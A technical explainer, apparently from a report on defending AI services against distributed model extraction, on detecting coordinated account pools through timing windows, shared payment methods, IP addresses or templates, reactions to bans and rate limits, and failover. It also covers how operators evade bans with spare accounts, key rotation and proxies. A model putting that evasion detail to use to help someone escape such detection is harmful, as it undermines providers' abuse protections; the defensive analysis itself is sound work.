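Community detection can separate groups that have already merged. The Louvain algorithm, which many of the studies use, looks for a division with high modularity. Modularity is the share of links that fall within groups, minus the share expected if the links were random but each account had the same number of them. Suppose three false links connect two groups of 50 accounts, and every account is linked to all the others in its group, which makes 1,225 links per group. The modularity is zero if the accounts are treated as one group and about 0.5 if they are treated as two, so the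 algorithm would separate them.

Modularity works less well for small groups in a very large network. If the whole network had more than about three million links, merging these two groups would raise the modularity even if only one false link connected them. An analyst can avoid this by finding the connected components first and running community detection on each one separately, as long as no giant component has formed.

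Mannocci and colleagues also describe studies that gradually raise the similarity threshold to see how the groups break up. If a group splits in two at a threshold of 0.5 but both parts hold together until 0.9, the connection between the parts was weak and may have been false.

These calculations all assume that false links are independent, which is often wrong. If an operator starts 50 accounts at exactly the same moments, an unrelated account that matches one of them will match them all. Two such groups therefore behave almost like two single accounts, and the chance of a false merger may be closer to 0.1 percent than to 92 percent. But if they do merge, as many as 2,500 false links appear at once. Requiring several links or using community detection won't separate the groups, so the analyst would need logs from another period or a different constraint object.

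Facebook limited the damage from wrongly merged groups by reversing an account's action only if every other account in the group had taken a matching action. If a single link merged two groups, an action in one would usually have no match among most accounts in the other, so Facebook would not reverse it. A provider could similarly ban an account only if it directly matches most of its group.

### What AI accounts can share besides timing

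Accounts that only query a model have no public target in common, so an AI provider needs other constraint objects, such as the IP address, payment method, prompt template or model version.

How much a shared trait tells us depends on how often unrelated accounts share it. Suppose 60 percent of requests go to one model version, 30 percent to a second and 10 percent to a third. Two unrelated requests then use the same version 46 percent of the time, so requiring a match removes only about half of the chance coincidences. An old version that one account in a thousand still uses is much more informative, because only about one unrelated pair in a million would share it.

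Fewer accounts usually share an IP address than a model version, but an operator can easily change addresses. The two million accounts that SynchroTrap flagged had used about 1.2 million addresses, some of which belonged to proxies, hosting companies and cloud services such as Amazon's. Honest API customers also commonly use cloud addresses, and unrelated programs on the same hosting service may share one.

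Payment methods are harder to vary than IP addresses, because a card normally belongs to the whole account while an IP address can change from one request to the next. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* quotes one provider's description of a campaign that combined synchronized traffic with shared payment methods. A shared card helps narrow down which accounts to compare, but because it applies to all their requests, it doesn't make any particular coincidence in timing more surprising. It is often strong evidence even without timing, although a company may use one card to pay for several employees' accounts.

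A prompt template is fixed text that a program adds to every question, such as instructions for formatting the answer. A provider can compare templates without anyone reading them by converting each one into a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. But an operator could avoid an exact match by changing one word, because that changes the hash. Popular software may also give thousands of unrelated users the same template. A provider could reduce these false matches by giving common templates less weight, as some co-action networks do with popular targets.

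*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) shows that prompt content can both help and mislead. It tested a method that looks for groups of accounts whose prompts concentrate on topics rare in ordinary traffic. The method detected 79 percent of campaigns that sent generated math problems, and 94 percent when the problems came with a fixed template. But it also raised an alarm in 79 to 80 percent of weeks when groups of three or ten accounts were legitimately testing a model on a public set of math questions. Two research teams running the same public test could easily also share a template.

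*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) likewise treats repetitive prompts as a sign of copying. It models a copying account as sending prompts from narrow templates about 3 seconds apart, and an honest heavy user as sending prompts with varied phrasing about 12 seconds apart. These are settings for modeled accounts, so they don't show how well the signals would work on real ones.

If a provider uses several constraint objects, it has to decide how many must match. Suppose it builds a separate network for each of the four objects, each with an independent false-link rate of 0.1 percent. If a link in any network is enough to connect two accounts, two unrelated groups of 50 accounts will almost certainly merge. If the same two accounts must be linked in at least two networks, the chance of a merger falls to about 1.5 percent. The stricter rule will miss accounts that share only one of the objects,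 such as those that use the same template but have different addresses, cards and model versions.

Grouping accounts by what they share will also group people from the same office, university course or research team. LinkedIn therefore first grouped accounts with common characteristics and then classified each group as benign or malicious, according to @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), a summary of a conference talk.

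## Choosing the time window

Whether two accounts look connected can depend on the matching window. Suppose each account starts 20 sessions in the same 40 working hours. A script opens five of the second account's sessions 20 to 40 seconds after a session on the first, and all the other sessions start at random. The coincidence formula shows what an analyst would typically see with four different windows.

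| Matching window | Coincidences expected by chance | Typical number for this pair | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.06 | 0 | certain |
| 1 minute | 0.33 | 5 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 15 minutes | 5 | 10 | 1 in 31 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 25 | 1 in 6 |

The ten-second window is too narrow to include any of the five linked sessions. The one-hour window includes them all, but they are hard to notice among 20 chance matches. Only the one-minute window gives strong evidence, and an analyst who doesn't know how the script works has no obvious reason to choose it.

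### Three kinds of window

The formula covers the same length of time before and after each event. Many studies of social platforms instead divide the log into windows and count a match when two accounts act in the same one. In the simplest version, each window starts when the previous one ends, so two actions a second apart can fall in different windows. If the windows have length L, two actions separated by a shorter gap g fall in the same window with probability 1 − g/L, so one-minute windows miss a third of pairs 20 seconds apart.

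The invented log of accounts A, B and C contains eight pairs of matching events. The two events in each pair happen to fall within the same clock minute, so one-minute windows that start on the minute keep all eight pairs together. Windows that start 30 seconds later would split five of them.

Overlapping windows reduce this problem. If windows have length L and a new one starts every s seconds (the stride), two actions always share at least one window when they are at most L − s apart, and never when they are L or more apart. One-minute windows with a stride of 12 seconds therefore include every pair up to 48 seconds apart, but there are five times as many windows to process than without overlap. Two almost simultaneous actions also share about five windows, and an analyst who counts this as five matches will overstate the evidence.

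With action-centered windows, the analyst places a window around each action, without fixed boundaries, and counts what the other account does inside it, as the formula assumes. Two actions match if and only if they are no further apart than the chosen gap. Matches can therefore form chains. For example, if the gap is one minute and three accounts act at 10:00:00, 10:00:50 and 10:01:40, the second matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match each other.

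Longer windows take more computing because each contains more actions to compare. Weber and Falzon (2021), in *Temporal Nuances of Coordination Network Semantics*, searched four days of Twitter data for accounts that had reposted the same post. The search took less than five minutes with ten-second windows and almost nine hours with 15-minute windows.

### A test on 14 influence campaigns

Researchers have used windows from one second to a week, usually without testing the choice. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested different windows on data from 14 social media campaigns whose accounts were already known. They linked two accounts if both reposted the same post within a window, and weighted the link by the number of posts the accounts had in common. They merged the network from each window with the next one and used the Louvain algorithm to find groups.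 They repeated this with windows of 10 seconds, 1 minute, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 6 hours, 12 hours and 1 day, and overlaps of 0, 50 and 80 percent.

The precision measure covers only windows in which campaign accounts made up the majority of at least one group. Precision was often very high for the shortest windows and generally fell as they grew longer, because more ordinary users had time to repost the same posts. Since the measure leaves out windows without a majority group, it doesn't measure how often an investigator who followed up every group would be wrong.

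Short windows worked for only some campaigns. In the Egypt/UAE campaign, more than 80 percent of even the short windows contained a majority group, but almost none did in the Armenia campaign. These figures include groups made up of ordinary users, and the table gives averages for adjacent windows.

| Window | Egypt/UAE: groups | Egypt/UAE: shared posts per link | Armenia: groups | Armenia: shared posts per link |
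|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.3 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 15 minutes | 3.0 | 12.2 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 hour | 3.8 | 21.2 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 12 hours | 7.0 | 31.0 | 59.8 | 1.5 |
| 1 day | 14.0 | 1.5 | 77.0 | 1.8 |

With 15-minute windows, linked accounts in the Egypt/UAE data shared about 12 posts, while those in the Armenia data shared about one. The Egypt/UAE figure falls sharply with one-day windows. Panayiotou and colleagues don't explain the drop, but many loosely connected ordinary users may be lowering the average. The researchers warn that the number of shared posts is a poor guide to who is in a group. Some groups that shared few posts consisted almost entirely of campaign accounts, and a group that shares many may include ordinary users.

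Short windows can also be used to detect a campaign even if few of them contain a majority group. A day has 8,640 ten-second windows, and accounts that act together in one quick burst a day would appear in only one or two of them.

Overlapping the windows made little difference to precision or recall, the share of campaign accounts that appear in any group. Panayiotou and colleagues acknowledge that merging neighboring windows may have hidden some of the benefit of overlap. Two accounts that repost on opposite sides of a boundary get no direct link, but they can still join the same group through a third account that matches both. Repetition probably helped too, since accounts that match hundreds of times can lose a third of their matches and stay connected. A new account with three sessions may not, so action-centered windows are safer for accounts with so little activity.

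The study covers only reposts and one clustering method, and Panayiotou and colleagues call for tests with others. An AI provider would also have to repeat the test on its own data, because the speed of reposting depends partly on how soon people see a post, which has no equivalent in requests to a model.

### Weighting matches by their time gap

With a fixed one-minute window, a gap of 59 seconds counts fully and a gap of 61 seconds doesn't count at all. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replace this cutoff with a weight that falls gradually as the gap grows. The link between accounts u and v has the weight

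w(u, v) = Σₖ Σ e^(−βΔt) / (nₖ − 1)

Here k is an object that both accounts used, such as a hashtag, and nₖ is the number of accounts that used it. Δt is the time from an action by one account to the next matching action by the other, and β sets how quickly the weight falls. The inner sum runs over all these gaps, whichever account acted first.

Suppose one account uses an IP address at 10:00 and 10:15, and another uses it at 10:02. The gaps are 2 and 13 minutes. If β is 0.1 per minute, they contribute 0.82 and 0.27. The link has a weight of 1.09/4, or 0.27, if five accounts use the address, but 0.01 if 101 accounts use it.

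The analyst still has to choose β. Iannucci and colleagues try many values and keep the one that gives the network the highest modularity. They do this separately for each kind of action, so reposts and hashtags can have different time scales. This doesn't require any accounts whose controller is known. But because this choice makes the groups look as distinct as possible, their distinctness is no longer independent evidence that they are real. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their method also groups ordinary accounts, even when those accounts match only by chance.

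The study compared 20 methods and variants on 26 labeled campaigns. For each campaign account in a group of at least two, it calculated the share of the group that belonged to the campaign. The main measure was the average of these shares. On this measure, the study's full method, which combined reposts, hashtags, mentions and links, had the best average rank, at 3.12. A method that used only mentions and a fixed five-minute window had an average rank of 3.38, but it came first when the ranks were averaged over all six measures.

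The full method's lead may owe more to combining four kinds of action than to the gradual weighting. For single kinds of action, the results were mixed:

| Action | Average rank with gradual weighting | Average rank of the best short fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 8.00 | 3.38 |
| Hashtags | 8.81 | 5.58 |
| Reposts | 5.85 | 11.08 |
| Links | 9.54 | 9.96 |

The methods differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. The measure gives pure groups high scores but doesn't count missed accounts. In the UAE campaign, the full method's best group consisted entirely of campaign accounts but contained only 3 percent of them.

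In one simulation, six accounts worked together, but some were silent in each period, as they might be if an operator rotated them. With only one kind of action, the method split them into two groups, but adding a second kind put all six in one group.

### Looking for a regular delay

A script might always start one account 20 minutes after another. A one-minute window would miss this, and gradual weighting would give it little weight unless β was small. *Inferring Temporal Dependencies from Social Time Series with the Cross-Correlogram* (Smart, Lambiotte and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from neuroscience that can reveal such delays. The analyst measures the time from every event on one account to every event on the other and plots the results as a histogram. A regular 20-minute delay appears as a peak at 20 minutes.

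If two unrelated accounts each start 20 sessions in the same 40 hours, a one-minute bin of the histogram should contain about 20 × 20 / 2,400, or 0.17, pairs of starts. The probability of five or more pairs in the bin at 20 minutes is about one in a million. But an analyst who doesn't know the delay might check all 120 bins from an hour before to an hour after, and the probability that at least one contains five or more is about one in 9,000.

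Daily rhythms can also create peaks. Smart and colleagues simulated two independent streams whose daily cycles were six hours apart, and the histogram had a peak at six hours. They correct for this by calculating the expected number in each bin from how busy each stream is at different times of day. The correction has to fit the actual rhythm, because using a curve with one daily peak for streams with two gave a false-positive rate of about 86 percent. Estimating the rhythm from the data avoided this problem.

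They then applied the method to the times of 3.1 million posts on X, formerly Twitter. For some hashtags about television, the delays matched known broadcast times. These real delays came from a broadcasting schedule, so they don't show that the people posting had a common controller.

### Models of how one account's activity predicts another's

A point process is a mathematical model of events that occur at particular moments. Its intensity function gives the rate at which events are expected at any time, given what has happened so far. In a Hawkes process, a common model for social media, each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. The intensity for account i is

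λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ αᵢⱼ κ(t − tⱼ)

The first term, μᵢ, is the account's usual rate. The sum adds a contribution from every earlier action, where tⱼ is the time of an action by account j. The number αᵢⱼ measures how strongly an action by j raises the rate of i, and the function κ makes this effect fade with time.

Suppose an account usually sends 0.5 requests an hour, and each request from a second account initially raises that rate by 3 an hour. If the effect fades as e^(−6t), with t in hours, the rate is 3.5 right after the second account's request, 1.6 after ten minutes and almost back to 0.5 after an hour. On average, each request from the second account then leads to 3/6, or 0.5, extra requests from the first.

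A large α means that activity on one account helps predict activity on the other. It doesn't show that one account causes the other to act, since the same pattern could result from one operator running both, a shared schedule or an outage.

A Hawkes process for 100,000 accounts has 10 billion values of α, far too many to estimate separately. Researchers can instead represent each account by a short list of numbers and calculate α from the two accounts' lists. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also uses such lists, but replaces the fixed formula with a neural network called AMDN-HAGE. The network predicts from past activity which account will act next and when, and weights each past action by how much it contributes to the prediction. While learning to do this, it also sorts the accounts into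 groups based on their lists.

Sharma and colleagues tested it on 312 accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which tried to influence the 2016 US election, and on 1,713 ordinary accounts that discussed the election. None of the methods in the table was trained on labeled accounts.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering accounts by the posts they share | 20.6% | 51.0% |
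| Hawkes process | 38.7% | 36.5% |
| AMDN-HAGE | 94.1% | 55.8% |

About 15 percent of the accounts in this test belonged to the campaign. AMDN-HAGE flagged roughly 0.6 percent of the ordinary accounts. If only one account in a thousand belonged to a campaign, and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would be campaign accounts.

The network receives only account names and times, but the way these are grouped into sequences also provides information about targets. Sharma and colleagues built each sequence from an account's posts and other accounts' responses to them, so accounts appear together partly because they responded to the same post. Accounts on an AI service don't respond to one another's requests, so an analyst would need another way to divide the log into sequences.

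The weights were highest between pairs of campaign accounts, but fell faster with time than those between ordinary pairs. A small fraction of the connections between campaign accounts lasted more than 2,000 hours (almost three months), which suggests that coordination can last far longer than most matching windows.

Later results were less impressive. In the comparison by Iannucci and colleagues, AMDN-HAGE ranked 15th out of 20 on the main measure. They counted campaign accounts with fewer than ten relevant actions as misses, because they had removed these accounts before running the model. Sharma and colleagues also applied AMDN-HAGE to 119,298 accounts that discussed COVID-19, where nobody knew which accounts were coordinated. It found two unusual groups, in which Twitter had suspended about 12 percent of accounts, compared with 7.5 percent overall. One group promoted conspiracy theories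 about masks and vaccines. The other used hashtags from a liberal political movement and may just have been politically active people.

### Accounts that echo others

With any of these methods, a match alone doesn't show whether both accounts took part knowingly. Weber and Falzon describe "cheerleaders", accounts that repeatedly copy another account's actions soon afterwards. The copied account then appears in the group even if its owner has never heard of them. A cheerleader that copies many accounts can connect people who have nothing to do with one another.

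Weber and Falzon found a likely example in data from the 2020 Republican National Convention. Three accounts reposted the same posts as @TrumpWarRoom, an official campaign account, a total of 171 times, each time within ten seconds of its repost. @TrumpWarRoom was first every time, which suggests that the others were following it. Two of the three also matched each other 64 times, and each was first about half the time. Weber and Falzon consider this a sign of genuine coordination.

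Posting order alone cannot show whether accounts share a controller. An account that always posts second may belong to a stranger echoing the first, or it may be second on a list that a script works through. An operator can also have several accounts take turns promoting another, so that each promoter's timing matches the promoted account's but never another promoter's. If an analyst then removes the promoted account from the network as an innocent bystander, the promoters are no longer connected.

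Combining results from different times can create false connections between accounts. If one account matches a second in January and a third in June, a network for the whole period puts all three in the same group. Weber and Falzon suggest giving indirect connections, like the one between the second and third accounts, less weight when the matches are far apart in time or involve different objects.

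People cannot normally see one another's requests to an AI model, so echoing is less likely than on a social platform, but it can still happen through public output. Suppose one customer's program uses a model to write posts for a public feed, and a stranger's program uses the same model to reply to each post. The stranger's requests will always follow the customer's within seconds. If the stranger runs a pool of accounts that gets banned, the customer should not be banned with them.

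### Setting windows for an AI service

Requests to an AI service can arrive milliseconds apart, while a campaign can last for months, so no single window suits everything. Windows of a few seconds may work for requests, while rarer events, such as session starts or new keys, allow windows of minutes or hours.

An analyst should therefore report the results for several windows, including those that show no connection. The differences can be informative. In the example at the start of this section, the five linked sessions appear with a one-minute window but not with a ten-second one, which indicates a delay of between ten seconds and one minute.

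The analyst should choose these windows before looking at the suspect accounts. Someone who notices that two of them twice started sessions 70 seconds apart might choose a 75-second window, which would guarantee two matches. A provider could instead base the windows on typical gaps between accounts that it knows share a controller, such as those of a customer who has declared several projects. These windows may not suit an operator who works differently, which is another reason to use several.

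Each extra window counts as another comparison, so with four windows the Bonferroni correction multiplies the example's one-minute p-value by four, from one in 38,000 to one in 9,500.

The period covered by the logs can also affect which accounts an analyst groups together. Weber and Falzon plotted a year of activity for a group of Internet Research Agency accounts. Three of them followed similar patterns in September and October 2016, but then one diverged. An analyst with data from only the last two months of the year might not have included it in the group. For a year-long campaign, it is therefore worth analyzing each month separately as well as the whole period.

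## Reactions to bans, rate limits and other events the provider controls

Two accounts may start sessions at the same moment because an outside event prompted both. A sign-up that follows a ban is stronger evidence of a shared controller, because a ban affects only one account and usually only the people who use that account know about it. If another account signs up a few minutes after a ban, and the same thing happens after most later bans, whoever runs the new accounts probably knew about the bans. The same reasoning applies when one account reaches its rate limit.

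### Counting what follows a ban

A provider can test for such reactions in four steps:

1. Choose a suspected pool using evidence other than the timing of bans, such as a payment card or a range of IP addresses. Use the same rule to decide which later accounts belong to it.
2. Take each ban in the pool as time zero and record whether the pool gains an account in the next ten minutes. An account counts if it is new or has just become active after a long silence.
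3. Make the same check at times without a ban, matched to the bans by hour of the week and by how busy the pool was just before.
4. Compare how often the pool gained an account in the two cases.

The first step prevents circular reasoning. Across the whole service, bans are so frequent that some new accounts would always follow one.

Climate researchers call this kind of test event coincidence analysis. *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) used it to study whether floods trigger epidemics. The paper's trigger coincidence rate is the share of triggering events followed by at least one response within the window. Several responses to one event count once, so opening five accounts after a ban raises the rate no more than opening one.

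If a pool gains N accounts at random times in a period of length T, the probability that at least one arrives within a time w after a particular ban is

q = 1 − (1 − w/T)^N

The probability that this happens after at least k of n bans is then

P = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n bans.

Suppose a suspected pool gains 455 accounts in 30 days. The chance q that it gains at least one account in a random ten-minute window is then 10 percent. The provider bans 12 of the pool's accounts, and the pool gains an account within ten minutes of nine of those bans. If the bans had no effect on when accounts were added, the probability of nine or more such matches would be about 1.7 in 10 million. A provider that searched 10,000 candidate pools like this one would expect about 0.002 such cases by chance.

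To calculate a likelihood ratio, the analyst also needs the probability of this result if the operator does replace banned accounts. Without data on operators, the analyst can treat every replacement rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The probability of exactly nine reactions to 12 bans is then one in 13, which makes the likelihood ratio about 480,000. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence that the pool reacts to bans. It would overstate the case for common control if people who shared a banned account each opened their own.

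Donges and colleagues also define the precursor coincidence rate as the share of responses that follow a trigger. If one account followed each of the nine bans, this rate is 9/455, or 2 percent. The operator apparently replaces banned accounts quickly, but nearly all of the pool's growth has some other cause.

### Why the comparison times matter

The result depends heavily on q, the share of ten-minute spans in which the pool gains an account. If all 12 bans came during the operator's working hours, when q is 30 percent, the probability of nine or more reactions rises to about one in 590. About 17 of 10,000 candidate pools would then pass by chance.

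A sudden rise in sign-ups can also cause a ban by triggering the provider's detection system, and more sign-ups may then follow simply because the rise continues. The analyst can check for this by also counting the new accounts in the ten minutes before each ban.

An analyst who compares bans with random moments may end up measuring how busy the pool is. Matching comparisons by activity level made a large difference in a study of payment fraud. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for the payment company Ant International on customers' transaction histories, partly to recognize when customers switch cards after a decline. During training, the model had to pick out the true continuation of each history from a set of alternatives. When the alternatives had similar activity levels, the finished model caught 24.62 percent of the risk in a digital wallet business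 while flagging 0.5 percent of transactions. With random alternatives, it caught only 5.64 percent. Han and colleagues explain that a model can often reject random alternatives by their volume alone, without learning how customers use their cards.

The formula for P also assumes that the bans are much further apart than the window is long. If the provider banned the 12 accounts in four batches of three, one new account could count as a reaction to three bans. Reactions to nine of the 12 bans would then be reactions to three of the four batches, which has a probability of about one in 270. Donges and colleagues recommend simulations when this assumption fails. They also describe null models that reproduce the bursts typical of human activity.

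*Disentangling synchrony from serial dependency in paired event time series* (2019) adds a correction for the end of the log. If the provider bans an account four minutes before the log ends, most of the ten-minute window after the ban is missing, so the analyst should leave that ban out.

An operator with two or three accounts has too few bans for this kind of test. The provider can still add up the results for many small pools, as Donges and colleagues do for floods and epidemics in different countries. Suppose 1,000 small pools have one ban each, and each pool has a 1 percent chance of gaining a new account in the window by coincidence. About ten pools would then gain one. If 60 do, about 50 of them are probably real reactions to the ban, but the provider can't tell which ones from the total.

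### Dormant accounts and resumed work

Some people create a spare account before they are banned. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026), a study of how children get around age checks on social media, quotes a 13-year-old whose account had been banned but who already had another "that I'd made in case". When such an account becomes active may link it to the ban, even though its sign-up date does not.

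Suppose a suspected pool contains 40 dormant accounts, each of which would become active by chance about once a year. The probability that any of them does so in the ten minutes after a particular ban is about one in 1,300. Among a million such accounts across the whole service, about 19 would become active in an average ten-minute span. Providers can also prompt dormant accounts to become active, for instance by emailing inactive customers that their credit is about to expire.

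The work may also continue on another account. If a program is sending 10,000 questions to a model and the provider bans its account after question 6,213, the operator still needs the remaining answers. A second account that starts at question 6,214 is much stronger evidence of a shared controller than one that only signs up soon after the ban. A provider that keeps a hash of each question can look for this without reading the questions, but only if it has seen the same list before or the second account repeats some of them.

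A refused request is easier to trace because the operator usually still wants it answered. If account G's request is refused and account H sends a request with the same hash two seconds later, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence unless the text is very common. The length can also link the accounts, because a program that continues a long conversation on another account normally resends the earlier messages. A refused request of 41,312 tokens on G may therefore reappear on H with exactly 41,312 tokens.

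### Key rotation and failover

Many programs respond to a rate limit with failover, automatically resending the refused request through another key. This gets around the limit only if the second key has a separate limit.

Refusals can be far more frequent than bans, so evidence of failover can build up within hours. The analyst can check whether H becomes active seconds after G is refused, whether H's extra traffic roughly matches G's excess, and whether H goes quiet when G is allowed to resume. If G has to wait 12 seconds once and 37 seconds another time, and H is active for about as long each time, a common outside cause is unlikely.

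High demand can produce a similar pattern. A major news story might push one news app over its limit while also making an unrelated app busier. To separate the two explanations, the provider can compare minutes when G attempted slightly more requests than its limit with minutes when it attempted slightly fewer. Suppose the limit is 1,000 requests a minute. Demand is nearly the same whether G attempts 990 or 1,010, but the provider refuses requests only at 1,010. If H becomes active in 6 percent of the minutes just below the limit and in 60 percent of those just above it, the refusals are the most likely reason.

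Key rotation can mean regularly replacing old keys with new ones, which security teams do to limit the damage if someone steals a key. The operator of an account pool may instead rotate among its keys, sending each request through the next one on a list. This can keep every account below its rate limit, so there may be no refusals to study.

A ban can still reveal this second kind of rotation, because the remaining accounts have to take over the banned account's work. Suppose four accounts each send about 100 requests every ten minutes. After one is banned, the other three together send 400 instead of 300. If requests arrive independently, the three accounts' total typically changes by about 25 from one ten-minute period to another by chance, so the increase stands out after a single ban. In a pool of 100 accounts, the remaining 99 take on the same 100 extra requests, but their usual total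 of 9,900 typically changes by about 140 by chance. Even after 12 bans, if the operator replaced each banned account before the next ban, the combined increase would be only about 2.5 times the random variation. Real traffic is less regular than this, so a provider would need still more bans.

### How banned users return to Wikipedia

The study of Wikipedia by Niverthi and colleagues has the best measurements of what people do after a ban. It includes 8,551 pairs of a banned account and its replacement, but only for each owner's first return, so it doesn't cover repeated bans.

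The median delay between the ban and the new account was about 4 days and 20 hours, with a standard deviation of 255 days. A ten-minute window would have missed most of these returns, and a five-day window would have caught about half. But a five-day window is useless for a pool that gains 15 accounts a day, because every ban would appear to trigger a new account. Long windows can work when new accounts are rare. In a pool that gains one account a month, the probability of a new account in any five days is only about 15 percent.

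Niverthi and colleagues trained classifiers for three tasks. The last column gives the probability that the classifier ranked a random true case above a random false one.

| Task | False cases | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Predict at the time of a ban whether the user will return | Banned users not known to have returned | 78% |
| Recognize a returning user after three edits | New accounts with no known misconduct | 85% |
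| Recognize a returning user among accounts reported for misconduct | Other malicious accounts | 90% |

They then had a classifier match accounts known to belong to returning users with the earlier accounts they replaced. For each one, it chose from about 50 recently banned accounts, and the right one was among its top five choices 99.2 percent of the time. An AI provider would usually have a much longer list. A provider banning accounts at the rate Anthropic reports would ban about 300,000 during the median delay on Wikipedia.

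Timing features alone did no better than chance in the first two tasks, ranking cases correctly 48.7 and 49.9 percent of the time. But the second task was designed in a way that made the delay much less informative. Each false case was an account opened after the same ban and within a day of the real replacement, so true and false pairs had similar delays. The timing features were also mainly dates and durations, and did not include the hours when people edited.

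The pages that people edited were more informative. The pages edited by the two accounts overlapped by an average of 12 percent for true pairs and 0.01 percent for pairs of unrelated malicious accounts. The overlap was only slightly smaller after longer delays. Of the new accounts, 31.8 percent lasted longer than the accounts they replaced. The owners of these longer-lasting accounts had apparently changed how they behaved more than what they worked on, since the accounts had usernames less like the old ones and used fewer swear words, but overlapped slightly more in the pages they edited.

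All these people were caught at least twice, so the data exclude anyone who returned unnoticed. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's figure that its moderators identify only 10 percent of ban evaders. People who wait longer or change their interests may be harder to catch, which would make the true delays longer and the true overlap smaller. The researchers warn moderators against penalizing anyone on suspicion of ban evasion alone.

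### Disturbing one stream to look for an echo

An observer can deliberately create an event instead of waiting for a ban or a refusal. Zhang and Paxson considered this for tracing intruders: a monitor could delay or drop data on one network connection and see whether the disturbance appeared on another. They decided only to observe, because this is simpler, leaves the network undisturbed and works even when the monitor cannot alter the traffic.

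Other researchers turned the idea into a timing watermark, a hidden pattern of small delays. *Active Timing-Based Correlation of Perturbed Traffic Flows with Chaff Packets*, by Peng, Ning and colleagues, describes how it works. To write one bit, the observer picks eight pairs of packets at random and splits the pairs into two groups of four. Before any changes, neither group should have longer gaps between paired packets on average. To write a 1, the observer lengthens the gaps in the first group by delaying the second packet of each pair, and shortens the gaps in the second group by delaying the first packet of each pair. To write a 0, the observer does the reverse. Anyone who knows which packets to use can then read the bit from another connection by checking which group has the longer average gap.

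Peng and colleagues used delays of 600 milliseconds to encode 24 bits, and accepted a match if at most seven bits were wrong. If each bit read from an unrelated connection had an even chance of being correct, about 3 percent of such connections would be accepted.

They tested the method on 91 recorded connections to which they added random delays and dummy packets. With random delays of up to seven seconds and no dummy packets, their preferred version found more than 40 percent of true matches, while a leading method that only observes traffic found less than 10 percent. Dummy packets made the basic watermark almost unreadable. More elaborate versions could find it by trying combinations of packets, but this also made false matches more common. One version found every true match but wrongly accepted up to about half of the unrelated pairs. *Tracing Intruders behind Stepping Stones* (2005),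 a doctoral dissertation, also reports that watermarks work significantly better than observation alone against random delays.

Delaying one AI account's responses by 600 milliseconds would probably be useless for linking it to other accounts, because data doesn't normally pass between them. The delay would affect a second account only if that account's work depended on the first one's answers, as when one account writes computer code and another checks it. Refusing the first account's requests is more likely to change the second account's activity, because the operator's software may respond by moving work there.

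### Staggered limits and their cost

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) describes an Instagram experiment that shows how operators respond when a platform blocks or reverses their activity. The operators ran services that log in to their customers' accounts and automatically like photos or follow other users. The researchers divided accounts into ten equal groups. For six weeks, they blocked excessive activity in one group, removed excess follows a day later in another, and left a third alone as a control.

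When Instagram blocked follows, the services immediately reduced their activity to just below the threshold and kept testing it. The speed suggests that software made the adjustment. One service took three weeks to react to blocked likes. None reacted when Instagram removed follows a day after they were made, even when the researchers extended the removals to 90 percent of the accounts. A provider that wants to provoke a reaction therefore has to do something the operator will notice, but this can also teach the operator how to avoid detection. All the services eventually sent their likes through other networks, and one used a large set of proxies.

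The researchers already knew which accounts used each service, so they were not testing for common control. Similar reactions to a block would also have been poor evidence of it, because two of the services, Instalex and Instazood, were independently run franchises of the same parent organization, and one service's method of detecting blocks was also available in public code. A reaction is more informative if it occurs on an account the provider has not acted against.

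An AI provider could test whether a suspected pool of accounts has one controller by temporarily lowering the rate limit of one account and watching whether the others get busier. Suppose that on each of ten days it divides an hour into 12 five-minute slots and randomly chooses one in which to limit account G. If the other accounts are unconnected to G, there is a one in 12 chance that their busiest slot will be the chosen one, and the probability of six or more matches in ten days is about one in 19,000. Because the slots are chosen at random, these odds hold however the accounts' traffic usually varies during the hour, and even if a news story makes every account busier. The provider therefore doesn't need the null model of daily rhythms that other methods require.

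This test can harm innocent customers. If a provider ran it on 1,000 suspected pools and 900 were innocent, it would interrupt innocent customers 9,000 times. Some of them might run medical or emergency services or have contracts that guarantee a level of service. DeKoven and colleagues received only a handful of complaints from legitimate users. On networks that those users shared with the services, the researchers had set thresholds that at most 1 percent of ordinary accounts would exceed. However, delaying an AI model's answer can do more harm than blocking a follow on social media.

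Gathering evidence from disruptions that happen anyway puts less burden on customers. After an outage, a provider may have to restore access gradually to avoid overloading its servers. If it does so in random order, it can check whether traffic on H falls whenever G comes back. This adds little burden as long as the random order doesn't prolong the outage for anyone with urgent needs. Using ordinary refusals adds no burden, but their timing isn't random, so the analyst still needs matched comparison times.

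### Innocent reactions

Failover is also a normal precaution. A company may have one organization registered with the provider for its public product and another for internal use, and switch between them when one reaches its limit. The timing would correctly indicate common control, but whether the company had broken any rules would depend on the provider's terms and any separate agreement with the company.

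Many companies use a gateway, a program that forwards their requests to one of several keys or providers and switches automatically when a request fails. If two unrelated customers use the same gateway software, they may both switch after exactly two seconds, so a matching delay can show that they share software but not that they share a controller. To test for a common controller, an investigator can check whether work moves to the second account when the provider refuses a request on the first, which shouldn't happen between unrelated customers.

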